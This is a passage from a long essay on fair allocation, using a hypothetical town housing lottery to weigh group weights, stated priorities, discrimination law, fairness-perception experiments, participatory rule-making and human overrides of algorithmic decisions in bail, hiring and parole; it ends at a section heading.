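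But a B family waiting for a home might reasonably prefer 3.5 flats to a principle that leaves B with two. It would be strange for the office to reject the safer option in the name of B's equal standing without asking B. The office could defend the cap much better if B's households had helped to choose it.

B would lose fewer flats in the long run if the weight in A's favour were temporary. If the office used weights of 2, 1.5 and 1.25 in three successive rounds and then switched to a fair lottery, B would lose about three flats altogether. With a permanent weight of 1.25, B would lose more than that by the sixth round. Phasing out the advantage gives A's households time to adjust, which is all that Sidgwick's argument about expectations supports. The main risk is that a future council will extend the deadline.

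### Open priorities and hidden weights

The office could also favour households for a stated reason instead of favouring a group. *The opportunities and risks of K-12 student placement algorithms*, from Brookings, describes how American cities do this with school places. Most cities that use placement algorithms give priority to certain categories of pupils and use a lottery to order the pupils within each category. Denver gives priority to siblings and to children who live near a school. New Orleans has given it to children whose schools were closing, and some schools in Washington, DC, give it to the children of staff.

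Suppose the housing office reserves two of the ten flats for a priority category, then draws lots for the other eight among everyone still waiting. The category could be households that care for a relative nearby (12 in A and 8 in B) or households that have lived in the town for twenty years (30 in A and 5 in B).

| Rule | Expected flats for A | Expected flats for B | Who gains over a fair lottery |
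|---|---|---|---|
| Two flats reserved for carers | 6.0 | 4.0 | 12 A households and 8 B households |
| Two flats reserved for long-term residents | 6.5 | 3.5 | 30 A households and 5 B households |
| Group weight of 1.25 | 6.5 | 3.5 | All 60 A households |

The priority for carers leaves the split between the groups unchanged, because carers make up a fifth of each group. The priority for long-term residents moves as many flats to A as the group weight does. But it also raises the chance for each of the five long-standing B households to 13.4%, and lowers it to 8.2% for A households that arrived recently. A group weight would favour an A household that moved in last month over a B household that had been there for forty years.

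An open priority can therefore help one group as much as favouritism does, and people will lobby for priorities that suit them. Brookings reports that relatively wealthy parents have pushed for priority for children who live in a school's zone, which improves access for families who can afford to live there. A priority for relatives of current tenants would be an especially bad choice for the housing office, because the biased officer chose those tenants and the rule would extend his favouritism to their families.

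If the council states a priority, people can challenge it. A B household can ask why twenty years of residence should matter more than five, or apply the swap test to the council's answer. If the weight is hidden, the household has no stated reason to dispute, and the results won't reveal much either. An outsider who only counted flats would need records from nearly 70 rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a weight of 1.25, compared with four or five rounds for the officer's bias.

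Secrecy also defeats the purpose of the weight, because an advantage that A's households don't know about won't make them more willing to accept the system. If the office tells them, B's households will find out too, and both groups will learn that a system advertised as impartial was not.

Dworkin drew a similar contrast in his essay. Justice William O. Douglas had suggested that law schools could reach much the same result as Washington's programme by grading some minority applicants' tests differently. Dworkin called this devious if a school did it deliberately to reach that result, and thought it better to judge the candid programme on its merits.

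Brookings recommends that school districts publish their goals and the code that assigns pupils. It also warns about who can get around the rules, citing two heads of Washington's public schools who left their jobs amid controversy over school places. One had given preference to close acquaintances and the other to his own child. An algorithm can take discretion away from individual schools while leaving it with the officials who run the district.

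### Where the law draws the line

A public office that favoured one religion in a housing lottery, for example by giving its households 1.25 tickets each, would almost certainly break the law in the US or Britain, even if it published the weighting. The US Fair Housing Act and Britain's Equality Act both generally prohibit housing providers from treating applicants worse because of their religion or race.

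The office couldn't easily defend itself by pointing to public anger. Chang cites *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), in which a state court denied a divorced mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The US Supreme Court overturned the decision. It accepted that private biases may be beyond the law's reach, but held that "the law cannot, directly or indirectly, give them effect". This ruling is close to Dworkin's principle.

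The law sometimes allows an organisation to help its own community. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court upheld a housing charity's policy of letting its homes in Hackney, London, only to Orthodox Jews, who faced particular disadvantages in finding suitable housing. The charity was using its own homes for the people it existed to serve. A town's general housing office, which serves everyone, could not use the same argument to help a group that already does better.

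If A and B are two ends of a town, neither law protects them as groups. But a rule about addresses or length of residence can still be unlawful if it disadvantages people of a particular race or religion without sufficient justification. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in England ruled against Hillingdon, a London borough that generally required ten years' local residence for its housing list. The rule disadvantaged Irish Travellers and non-British nationals, and the council had not justified it. A's households might propose a similar rule in good faith.

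American law on such rules is less settled. The Supreme Court accepted in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers policies with discriminatory effects, but President Trump told federal agencies in 2025 to give enforcement in such cases low priority. Private lawsuits can still force changes. New York City used to reserve half the flats in its affordable housing lotteries for people already living in the area. Black applicants sued, arguing that this preserved segregation. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed to cut the share to 20%, and later to 15%.

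Programmes that favour disadvantaged groups face limits too. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, so an American law school could no longer lawfully run the programme that Dworkin defended. A sibling priority doesn't mention race or religion and is usually lawful, but a district should still check whom the priority shuts out.

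### When several rules are impartial

Six flats is the impartial number for A only if all the households are equally needy and each gets one ticket. Under different assumptions, other rules could also count as impartial.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses John Taurek's argument about a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five others. Most people would save the five, but Taurek thought the lifeguard should toss a coin, because this gives all six an equal chance. Both sides can claim to count everyone equally. A housing office faces a milder version of this choice if households differ in size. Suppose A's households average two people and B's average three. The office could give one ticket to each household or one to each person, and the second would raise B's expected share to five flats.

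Need may also differ between the groups. Dworkin imagined a parent with two children, one dying of a disease that merely makes the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin for the last dose would not show equal concern for both. Suppose 30 households in A and 10 in B are in urgent need, which gives base rates of 50% and 25%. If the office lets flats only to urgent cases, chosen by lot, A can expect 7.5 flats.

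| Rule | Expected flats for A | Expected flats for B |
|---|---|---|
| One ticket per household | 6 | 4 |
| One ticket per person (two in each A household, three in each B household) | 5 | 5 |
| Urgent need first (30 households in A, 10 in B) | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Putting urgent need first splits the flats the same way as a group weight of 2, but it gives every urgent household in either group a 25% chance. If the office wanted to house only urgent cases and still split the flats six to four, it would have to give urgent A households a 20% chance and urgent B households a 40% chance. The office can equalise the groups' overall chances or the chances of urgent households, but not both.

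People's judgements of fairness seem to depend on such differences. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people about a hypothetical system for detecting cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three versions of a combined system: one that was 88% accurate for both races, one that was 83% accurate for both, and one that stayed at 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B.

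When participants saw no difference between the groups, or didn't know whether there was one, they preferred systems that were equally accurate for both. When they saw a gap, they gave their highest average ratings to the system that kept it. They rated it clearly above the system that averaged the two accuracies, and tended to rate it above the one that raised the weaker group to the stronger group's level, although that second difference was less certain.

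Participants' preferences depended partly on the source of the gap. When the race with the more accurate results also had 3 or 20 times as much training data, participants didn't clearly prefer any version. They accepted the gap more readily when the race with more data had the less accurate results, perhaps because they inferred that the task was harder for that race. A housing office would similarly need to ask what caused a gap in recorded need. If B's households stopped reporting problems because the officer never acted on them, his files would make A look needier than it is.

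Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original gap as a baseline and judged each system against it. A's households could likewise judge a system against the officer's eight flats. But the study is only a loose guide to how they would react. The researchers used accuracy as a substitute for base rates and recruited mostly people with some technical training. Their scenario also differed from a housing lottery because one group's results could improve without harming the other group.

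AI developers' published rules leave much of this choice to the office. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI asks them to treat similar people consistently. They shouldn't favour or disadvantage anyone solely because of demographic details or protected traits, unless the law and the context make it appropriate. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people with deeply different views. Its guidance on even-handedness is mainly about how to discuss contested questions, but Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse to help a business discriminate illegally against the people using its service. A model could follow either company's rules whether it gave one ticket to each household or one to each person.

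## Explanations, a say in the rule, and what they change

Suppose the housing office gives every household one lottery ticket and refuses to give group A extra weight. It can still try to win over A's households without reallocating any flats, either by explaining the lottery better or by giving households a say in the rule. In experiments, explanation alone has done little to win people over. Giving them a say has done more, but mostly among people who had no advantage to lose.

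### Dividing snacks with an algorithm

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, had 71 people in 23 small groups divide food that they could take home, such as crisps and chocolate bars. Each person gave points to the items they wanted. Spliddit, a free website for dividing things fairly, then chose the division that scored highest when the points each person received were multiplied together. A division worth 500 points to each of two people (a product of 250,000) therefore beats one worth 900 to one and 100 to the other (90,000), although both total 1,000 points.

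Participants rated the fairness of their share three times on a seven-point scale. They gave the first rating after seeing only the allocation, and the second after getting an explanation that consisted of a step-by-step description of the rule and a table of everyone's points and items. Each person could then try out other divisions on a screen, and the group could discuss the result and change it.

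| Fairness of own share | Allocation only | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who first thought it fair (44) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| People who first thought it less fair (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Everyone (71, weighted average) | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |

The average rating fell slightly after the explanation. Ratings from dissatisfied people rose by half a point, but people who give an unusually low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time anyway, so the rise is weak evidence that the explanation persuaded anyone.

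The interviews suggest why the effects were mixed. Explanation cleared up some false theories. One woman who thought she had received too much wondered whether the other participant "gave it all to me because I was a woman", then saw that he had only wanted a few things. But thirty people thought it unfair when the table showed that some had received far more points than others, including some who had got their own first choice and assumed that everyone else had too. Eight disagreed with the algorithm's idea of fairness once they understood it, including one who would have preferred more equal shares to a higher product. An A household that thinks long residence should count could likewise reject the lottery's rule once it was clearly explained.

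The chance to change the result raised ratings much more, even though only 22% of the groups changed anything. Seventeen people said that trying alternatives had shown them there was no better division. Others valued the conversation, where they learned, for example, that someone wanted a snack for a flight. This stage always came last and always included a discussion, so the study can't separate the effect of being able to change the result from the effect of talking.

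The housing office can't safely copy this stage. The snack groups were small and friendly, and mostly used their power to help whoever had received least. Sixty A households with the same power could vote themselves eight flats. The office could instead offer a simulator that lets people try other splits without imposing them. It would show that moving one flat from B to A raises each A household's chance by 1.7 percentage points and lowers each B household's by 2.5. But the snack groups came to accept their shares partly because they couldn't find a better split, and an A household would immediately find one that was better for itself.

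The lottery's simplicity probably doesn't count against it. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) cites experiments in which people thought the results of sophisticated procedures were no fairer than those of taking turns to choose.

### What an explanation can tell someone who has lost out

A household that didn't get a flat might want to know at least three different things, though offices often treat "explaining the system" as one task.

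| Question | What the office could answer |
|---|---|
| How does the system work? | "Every household gets one ticket, and the software draws ten." |
| Why did we get this result? | "The software didn't draw your ticket." |
| Why is the rule impartial? | "All the households are equally needy, so we give none of them better odds." |

Explaining how the system works can dispel rumours, such as that it secretly favours B, and can build trust if the rule sounds sensible. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment on peer grading in which trust rose when students learned how an algorithm adjusted their grades. But when students also saw the original grades and the adjustments, those with disappointing results trusted the system less. People could therefore respond well to an office's leaflet about the lottery but badly to the letter giving their results.

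An explanation of an individual result works best when it gives the person a fact they didn't know and can accept as a reason. One snack participant stopped minding that she had received her least favourite item when she saw that the other person had given it no points. A lottery provides no such fact. The office could most usefully add that 52 of A's 60 households went without a flat under the officer, compared with 54 now, so a household without one would probably have missed out before too. That may ease a household's disappointment, but it doesn't answer someone who objects to A's share as a group.

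The style of such explanations may not matter much. Morse and colleagues cite work by Binns and others (2018) in which style made no significant difference when each person saw only one. When people saw several, the style that justified a decision by pointing to a similar case did worst.

Explaining why the rule is impartial is most relevant to someone who has lost an advantage, because it gives a reason for the loss. But the effect can be small. In the hiring experiment by Morse and colleagues, describing a blind algorithm raised procedural fairness ratings only from 3.35 to 3.57 out of 5. The statistical explanations may have failed because people didn't absorb them. Participants who read that the algorithm ensured equal outcomes were not significantly more likely to believe this than the control group, who had read only a general promise of fair recruiting.

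When the researchers split the sample by gender, the blind algorithm's advantage appeared among women and non-binary people but not among men. This evidence is weak, but it is a warning for the housing office. The explanation had no effect on men, who are the participants most like group A if they suspect that blind hiring removes an advantage they used to have.

An A household could also hear this explanation as an accusation, because it implies that the household never deserved its old odds. Someone who already suspected this may find the old odds easier to give up, but someone who saw the officer as A's representative will hear only that the office has taken that representative away. The timing of the explanation probably matters too, as Boston's belated case for racial equity suggests.

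### A framework that changed people's choices

Explaining how to think about fairness might work better than explaining one rule. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested this with 109 science and engineering students in Zurich. The students read about an employment agency that used predictions to decide which job seekers would get coaching. The predictions worked out better for white job seekers than for Black ones. Each student chose the measure they thought best for comparing the two groups.

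About half the students picked one of four measures directly. The others used a framework in which their answers to two questions determined the measure. They first decided who benefits: everyone who gets coaching, only those who then find a job, or everyone whose prospects the agency predicts correctly. They then decided whether all job seekers deserve the same average benefit, or to compare only those who would find a job after coaching, since coaching the rest would use up money without result.

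| What the measure compares | Gap between the groups (percentage points) | Chosen without the framework (54 students) | Chosen with it (55 students) | Average fairness rating by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of correct predictions | 5 | 19 | 6 | 4.20 |
| Share who get coaching | 21 | 14 | 8 | 2.95 |
| Share who get coaching, among those it would help into work | 9 | 17 | 31 | 3.44 |
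| Share who get coaching and then a job | 23 | 4 | 10 | 2.50 |

The framework changed what students chose. Kandul and colleagues emphasise the rise in the last row, which they see as the measure closest to comparing people's actual benefits, and argue that the framework helped students make better-informed choices. The larger shift was towards the third row, and random answering could explain it. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to that measure, so a student who answered at random would have ended up there half the time. The researchers' own test couldn't distinguish the guided students' choices from random answers.

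After students had calculated the gap for their chosen measure, those with and without the framework rated the allocation about equally fair. The size of the gap mattered more, and a gap ten points larger went with a rating about 0.6 points lower. Students had judged the same allocation by different measures, and those whose measure showed the smallest gap were the most satisfied. Some of this may reflect who chose which measure, but it suggests that an office could make its system look fairer just by choosing which figure to publish.

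All these students were outsiders judging a fictional agency in another country. The housing office could expect a similar exercise to change how households describe fairness, but nothing in the results suggests that it would make A's households happier with six flats.

### Rules built from people's own judgements

An office could go further and let households write the rule. The most developed example comes from 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and sends it to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year helping staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations build an algorithm to choose the recipients instead (*WeBuildAI*, 2019).

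Each of the 23 participants answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, given facts such as local poverty and the distance a volunteer would have to drive. A computer model learned to imitate each person's answers. Participants could also write an explicit scoring rule, and of the 15 who finished the process, ten preferred the learned model and five their own rule. When a donation comes in, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the algorithm combines the rankings by the Borda rule. With three recipients, each ranking gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the last, and the recipient with the most points wins.

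The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. The half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20% of the donations, up from 5%. The median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5, so volunteers wouldn't have had to drive farther to distribute donations more equally. All the participants said being included made the algorithm seem fairer, and several became more sympathetic to the charity after seeing how hard the decisions were.

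But someone would lose under this system too. The organisation that did best under the human dispatchers got 59 donations in five months, while the algorithm gave no organisation more than 20. The researchers only simulated the new allocation, so no organisation had to accept fewer donations. The participants were also volunteers, nearly all of them white, who had spent hours with the researchers. One said he thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to trust the people building it. The people who eat the food did not have their own models in the system.

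Taking part can also reveal disagreements. One volunteer discovered that the charity's staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped build it, but she trusted the charity less.

Participation doesn't guarantee an impartial rule either. Suppose the housing office lets all 100 households rank three options: a fair lottery, a priority for long-term residents, and a weight of 1.25 for group A. If A's 60 households rank the weight first and the lottery last, and B's 40 have the opposite order, the Borda scores are 120 for the weight, 100 for the residents' priority and 80 for the lottery. The weight wins, which gives A's households an advantage under a rule the office can truthfully call democratic. The lottery wins only if more than ten A households reverse their order. If the office gives each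 group half of the total vote, the three options tie. The choice of how much each group's vote counts can therefore determine the result before anyone votes. At 412 Food Rescue, participants proposed giving the staff 46% of the vote and the recipient organisations 24%.

People who take part and lose may also not accept the result. *AI and Collective Decisions*, a 2026 paper on what political scientists call losers' consent, reports comments from people who had given interviews about policy proposals, voted on them, or both. One participant said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Another wanted a sentence or two about why a proposal had failed. In one version of the process, seeing how others had voted did the most to make the result seem legitimate. The housing office could easily provide both a short explanation and the vote count, although an A household might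 take the count as proof that B had outvoted it.

### Choosing before you know your position

The vote on the housing rule goes wrong because everyone knows which option helps them. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment that avoids this, in which people choose principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know what position they will have in that society, so they can't favour themselves.

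Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tried this in five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant harvested trees for money in a group of four. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants believed they were people. Some fields had many more trees than others. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. It could help the worst-off players, or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the best fields. Some participants knew their field when they chose, and others found out afterwards.

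In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst off. The effect wasn't significant in the fifth, where participants saw charts of the results labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of written descriptions.

After the harvest, participants learned what field they would have in another round and chose again. The revealing cases are the people whose original principle had helped them but would now work against them. In the second study, which had 890 participants, they kept their principle at these rates:

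| Original principle | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their position |
|---|---|---|
| Help the worst off | 66% | 30% |
| Collect as many trees as possible | 29% | 33% |

Support for helping the worst off mostly held when people learned that it would put them at a disadvantage, although a third of those who had chosen it behind the veil gave it up. Support for maximising the harvest mostly disappeared either way. The veil doesn't seem to make people loyal to whichever principle they chose.

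However, the comparison between the columns overstates the veil's effect. Everyone in the right-hand column had chosen a principle they knew would help them, so many had probably chosen it for that reason and dropped it when the reason disappeared. The second choice was also hypothetical, so people gave up no money by staying loyal to their principle. In the two smallest follow-up studies, one with openly artificial teammates and the other with the unlabelled principles, Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in loyalty between people who had chosen behind the veil and people who hadn't.

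The participants' reasons are more encouraging. In the first study, mentioning fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about half of the variation in what people chose behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for 6.5%. They gave these reasons after choosing, so some may be rationalisations, but people who mentioned fairness were also more likely to keep their choice when it turned out to disadvantage them.

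This matters for the housing lottery because self-interest behind the veil doesn't favour it. Someone who might turn out to be any of the 100 households has a 60% chance of being in A and a 40% chance of being in B. Under the officer, their overall chance of a flat is:

0.6 × 13.3% + 0.4 × 5% = 10%

That is the same as under the lottery. Harsanyi predicted that people behind the veil would maximise the average return, which would give them no reason to replace the officer unless they dreaded ending up in B or cared about fairness.

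Real households know which group they belong to, so an office could only approximate the veil. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an older experiment in which Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had 34 groups of five students compare principles for distributing income. The students first tried out principles in rounds that assigned them to an income class at random, then had to agree unanimously on one, and finally ranked the principles again. The housing office could similarly ask a panel from both A and B to agree on a rule for two unnamed groups of 60 and 40 households. It would then reveal that the groups are A and B, and ask each member privately whether they still supported the rule. Weidinger's results give some reason for hope, but her participants chose between helping the worst off and maximising a harvest, and did not have to answer to neighbours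 for their choice.

### When an office manufactures consent

An office could use all these methods to win acceptance for a bad rule. The earlier system that ranks households by address sends 9.3 of the ten flats to A, yet the office could truthfully announce that the system is blind to group membership. A similar statement raised perceived fairness in the hiring experiment, so the announcement would presumably reassure some B households, even though the rule leaves them almost none of the flats.

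Consultation can mislead people in a similar way. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory and interviewed 12 of their authors. Most of the projects consulted people on details but didn't let them make the key decisions. A housing office could likewise consult people on whether to draw monthly or quarterly after it had quietly settled on a weight for A.

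Forms can also limit what people tell an institution, a problem *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) examines in three public institutions. A questionnaire with boxes for household size and years of residence has no place for B's complaint that the officer passed it over for a decade.

The snack experiment shows how this can happen without bad intent. After seeing how their points had led to the result, twelve participants blamed people in the group instead of the algorithm. One told Lee and colleagues, "if you feel it's unfair, that's your fault". Seven found it hard to complain because their scores showed they had done well. In one group, someone wanted to give an item to a person who valued it more, but the two dropped the idea after a third member pointed out how far the giver's score would fall. The researchers warn that an interactive tool can create an illusion of fairness. They also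 worry that designers who learn that transparency upsets the people who get least may tell those people less.

Keeping quiet wouldn't avoid the problem, because people would come up with their own theories, as San Francisco's parents did. An office needs a way to tell whether it is informing people or only persuading them.

A good way to test whether an explanation informs people is to try the same kind of explanation on a rule that the office knows to be bad. An informative explanation should make people more willing to accept an impartial rule and less willing to accept a biased one. If explanations of this kind make people more willing to accept both, they raise acceptance whether or not the rule deserves it. The figures below are invented.

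| B households that accept the rule (of 40) | Fair lottery | Ranking by address |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 24 | 24 |
| "The system doesn't know which group you are in" | 30 | 30 |
| The number of flats each group can expect | 32 | 6 |

The statement in the second row is true, but it doesn't help B's households tell the two rules apart. The third row gives them the fact they need to do that. An office could run this test on a small sample before it writes to anyone, as long as it tells participants afterwards which rule is real.

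The office should also disclose the loss along with the reason for it. If its notice to A's households praises equal treatment but leaves out the fall from eight flats to six, the office is hiding what they would want to discuss. Both groups should get the same notice, so that nobody receives a version designed to keep them calm.

A consultation is genuine only if it can change something. An article on participatory AI in Tech Policy Press argues that public involvement should focus on particular models, standards or deployments that people's input could alter. The housing office could announce beforehand that households will decide whether carers get priority and whether tickets go to households or to individuals, but that it won't consider a weight for either group. Afterwards it should publish what it changed, what it refused to change, and why. It should also ask about the actual trade-off,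 which Boston's survey of parents largely failed to do, and include the people with the most to lose.

Guidance also needs checking. Kandul and colleagues warn that frameworks like theirs could steer people towards a conclusion someone else has chosen. As a simple precaution, the office can fill in the questionnaire at random a few hundred times before using it. If half the random responses lead to the same rule, as they would have in the Zurich experiment, the office shouldn't present that rule's popularity as the town's considered view.

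An office that follows this advice may get less acceptance than one that doesn't. B's households need the totals for each group to check that the system is impartial, but once the office publishes them, anyone in A who wants the officer back can use them to campaign against the system.

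## Human oversight, overrides and appeals

If explanations don't win over group A, the office could let a person make the final decision again. Many people would welcome that, partly because they expect a machine to ignore their circumstances. But the obvious person for the job is the housing officer, whose favouritism the system removed. An officer who can correct the system's mistakes can also take two flats from B and give them to A.

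### How fair people find a mixed procedure

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 people in the United States to judge how officials predict where violent crime will happen, which pupils will graduate if a school admits them, and where refugees will find work. Each participant read about one of four procedures, applied to all three settings. In one, a human decided alone, and in another, an algorithm decided and nobody could override it. In the other two, a human received the algorithm's assessment and had the final say. The human always analysed the case as well in one of these, but in the other usually relied on the algorithm and only sometimes looked into the case.

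Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Who decides | Policing | School admissions | Refugee matching | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, and a human who always analyses the case | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, and a human who sometimes does | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

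The algorithm alone came last in every setting, but only by about a third of a standard deviation from the best procedure, and all the averages were above the midpoint of the scale. Participants expected the procedure in which a human always analysed the case to be the most accurate, which partly explained its advantage. Expected accuracy didn't explain why they rated the algorithm alone lowest, since they thought it would be about as accurate as a human alone.

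The most popular procedure also saves no work, because a person still has to study every case. An office that wanted to save time would probably have a person sometimes check the algorithm's decisions, which participants found about as fair as using no algorithm.

In policing, participants rated a human alone no fairer than an algorithm alone. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that police abuses had damaged trust in officers. They cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser (2021), in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to police officers after seeing a picture that suggested Black people were underrepresented in the local force. A human seems to add little to perceived fairness when people doubt the human's impartiality, and B's households have good reason to doubt the housing officer's. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not tell participants whom the human favoured, so those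 who gave human oversight high ratings may have imagined a neutral overseer.

### Being able to appeal

A human can check decisions routinely or step in when someone complains. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested these separately. Its 267 participants read about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had rejected with the help of an algorithm. The researchers independently varied whether the bank explained the decision, whether an employee reviewed cases in which the algorithm had low confidence, whether Kim could appeal, and whether the loan was for a home or a holiday. When an appeal was available, some participants read that Kim could object and send new information to the same decision maker, while others read that a different human would decide again using the original information.

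Being able to appeal clearly raised ratings of procedural fairness, and accounted for about 14% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. Both kinds of appeal worked about equally well. Explanations made participants think the bank had informed Kim better, but didn't detectably make the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect on perceived fairness either (p = 0.95), and in an exploratory analysis it made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

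Appeals mainly improved correctability, one of Leventhal's six rules, and did less for Kim's sense of having a say. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants rated Kim's voice in the process −1.84 without an appeal, −0.81 with the chance to add information and −0.65 with a new human reviewer. A household might likewise agree that the office can fix its mistakes but still feel that nobody listened when the office wrote the rule.

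The two experiments' findings on oversight are closer than they seem. Yurrita's bank employee saw only the doubtful cases, much like the human in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment who sometimes checked, and who scored just 0.20 points higher than the algorithm alone. A study with 267 people would probably miss a difference that small. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a later study of 223 people, described a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. Participants thought a human working with AI was more capable and benevolent than AI alone, and those who thought the decision maker was capable and honest also found the process fairer.

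The evidence for appeals is stronger but comes mainly from one experiment about a stranger's loan. Yurrita and colleagues cite earlier work by Vaccaro and others in which none of several appeal designs made an algorithm seem fairer.

### What judges do with advice

American courts provide much of the evidence on how people use the power to override. Many give judges a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again, and some add a recommendation. Judges can ignore both. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment in which judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time.

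In June 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for these defendants rose by four percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that judges set more lenient bail after the change, but that Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges who dealt with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations. Albright's 2025 version of the paper leaves this result out of its abstract and introduction, so the result may be less secure than the finding that recommendations change decisions. But *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes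 earlier research that found a similar pattern, with judges in whiter counties complying more. That research also found that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

Racial disparities in overrides can arise within one judge's decisions or between judges, and each calls for a different check. If one judge overrides the score more often for Black defendants, an auditor can find the gap in that judge's record. But if judges who mostly see Black defendants ignore lenient advice for everyone, each judge's record can look even-handed while Black defendants across the state still do worse. Similarly, a council with a housing office at each end of town would need to compare the two offices as well as check each officer's record.

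Virginia's judges departed from the risk tool's advice in both good and bad ways. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that they sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same risk score, but also spared many young people the longer sentences that the tool would have led to. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews such evidence and concludes that discretion often adds new inconsistency and bias instead of correcting the algorithm's.

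Judges know things about a case that the score leaves out, so a gap between people with the same score does not prove favouritism. These comparisons also group cases by the defendant's race, not the judge's, so they show who loses from overrides but not whether judges favour their own group.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city used their extra knowledge well. They compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that a judge wouldn't look worse just for being more lenient. For 90% of judges, the algorithm's choices would have led to fewer missed hearings and new arrests. On average, overrides raised the rate of such misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by overriding the algorithm at random.

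The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In a survey, they reported giving more weight than the weaker judges did to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* gives the number of judges as 62, so the best tenth is only about six people.

The strong and weak judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. An office therefore can't identify its good overseers by counting their overrides.

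### Hiring, parole and child protection

Hiring managers also tend to do worse when they overrule a test. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into three groups, but managers could still hire anyone they wanted. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports that using the test lengthened the average hire's time in the job by about 15%. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires. Hoffman and colleagues think many of these managers were biased or mistaken, but how long employees stay doesn't show whether a manager favored friends or misjudged applicants.

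In Georgia, parole officers can change the level of supervision that a risk score recommends. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) examines 8,352 cases near the cut-offs between levels.

| | Officer followed the score | Officer chose stricter supervision | Officer chose lighter supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White parolees | 76% | 13% | 11% |
| Black parolees | 72% | 17% | 11% |

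Black parolees were about a third more likely to get stricter supervision than the score recommended, and no more likely to get lighter supervision. Some of the difference may have a legitimate explanation, since parolees whom officers supervised more strictly than recommended had more violent convictions on average (0.49, against 0.29 where officers followed the score) and had spent longer in prison.

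Assamidanov and Powell also found that the stricter supervision reduced reoffending, while lighter supervision had no significant effect. But closer supervision might have helped almost anyone, so this doesn't show that officers chose the right people. Even if overrides do some good on average, they can still burden one group more than others.

The clearest case of humans reducing a disparity comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports about children's welfare to investigate. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in which the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children. The workers' judgement reduced it to 9%, though a smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer if the groups' needs differ.

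Overrides therefore make decisions more impartial only when the system is more partial than the person overriding it. In the housing example, a lottery that ignores groups gives the officer no favouritism to correct, but he could introduce his own by overriding it. If the office had instead bought the system that ranks households by address, A would get 9.3 of the ten flats. An officer who wanted A to have eight would then improve B's position by overriding the system, despite his bias.

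### Warning people about bias

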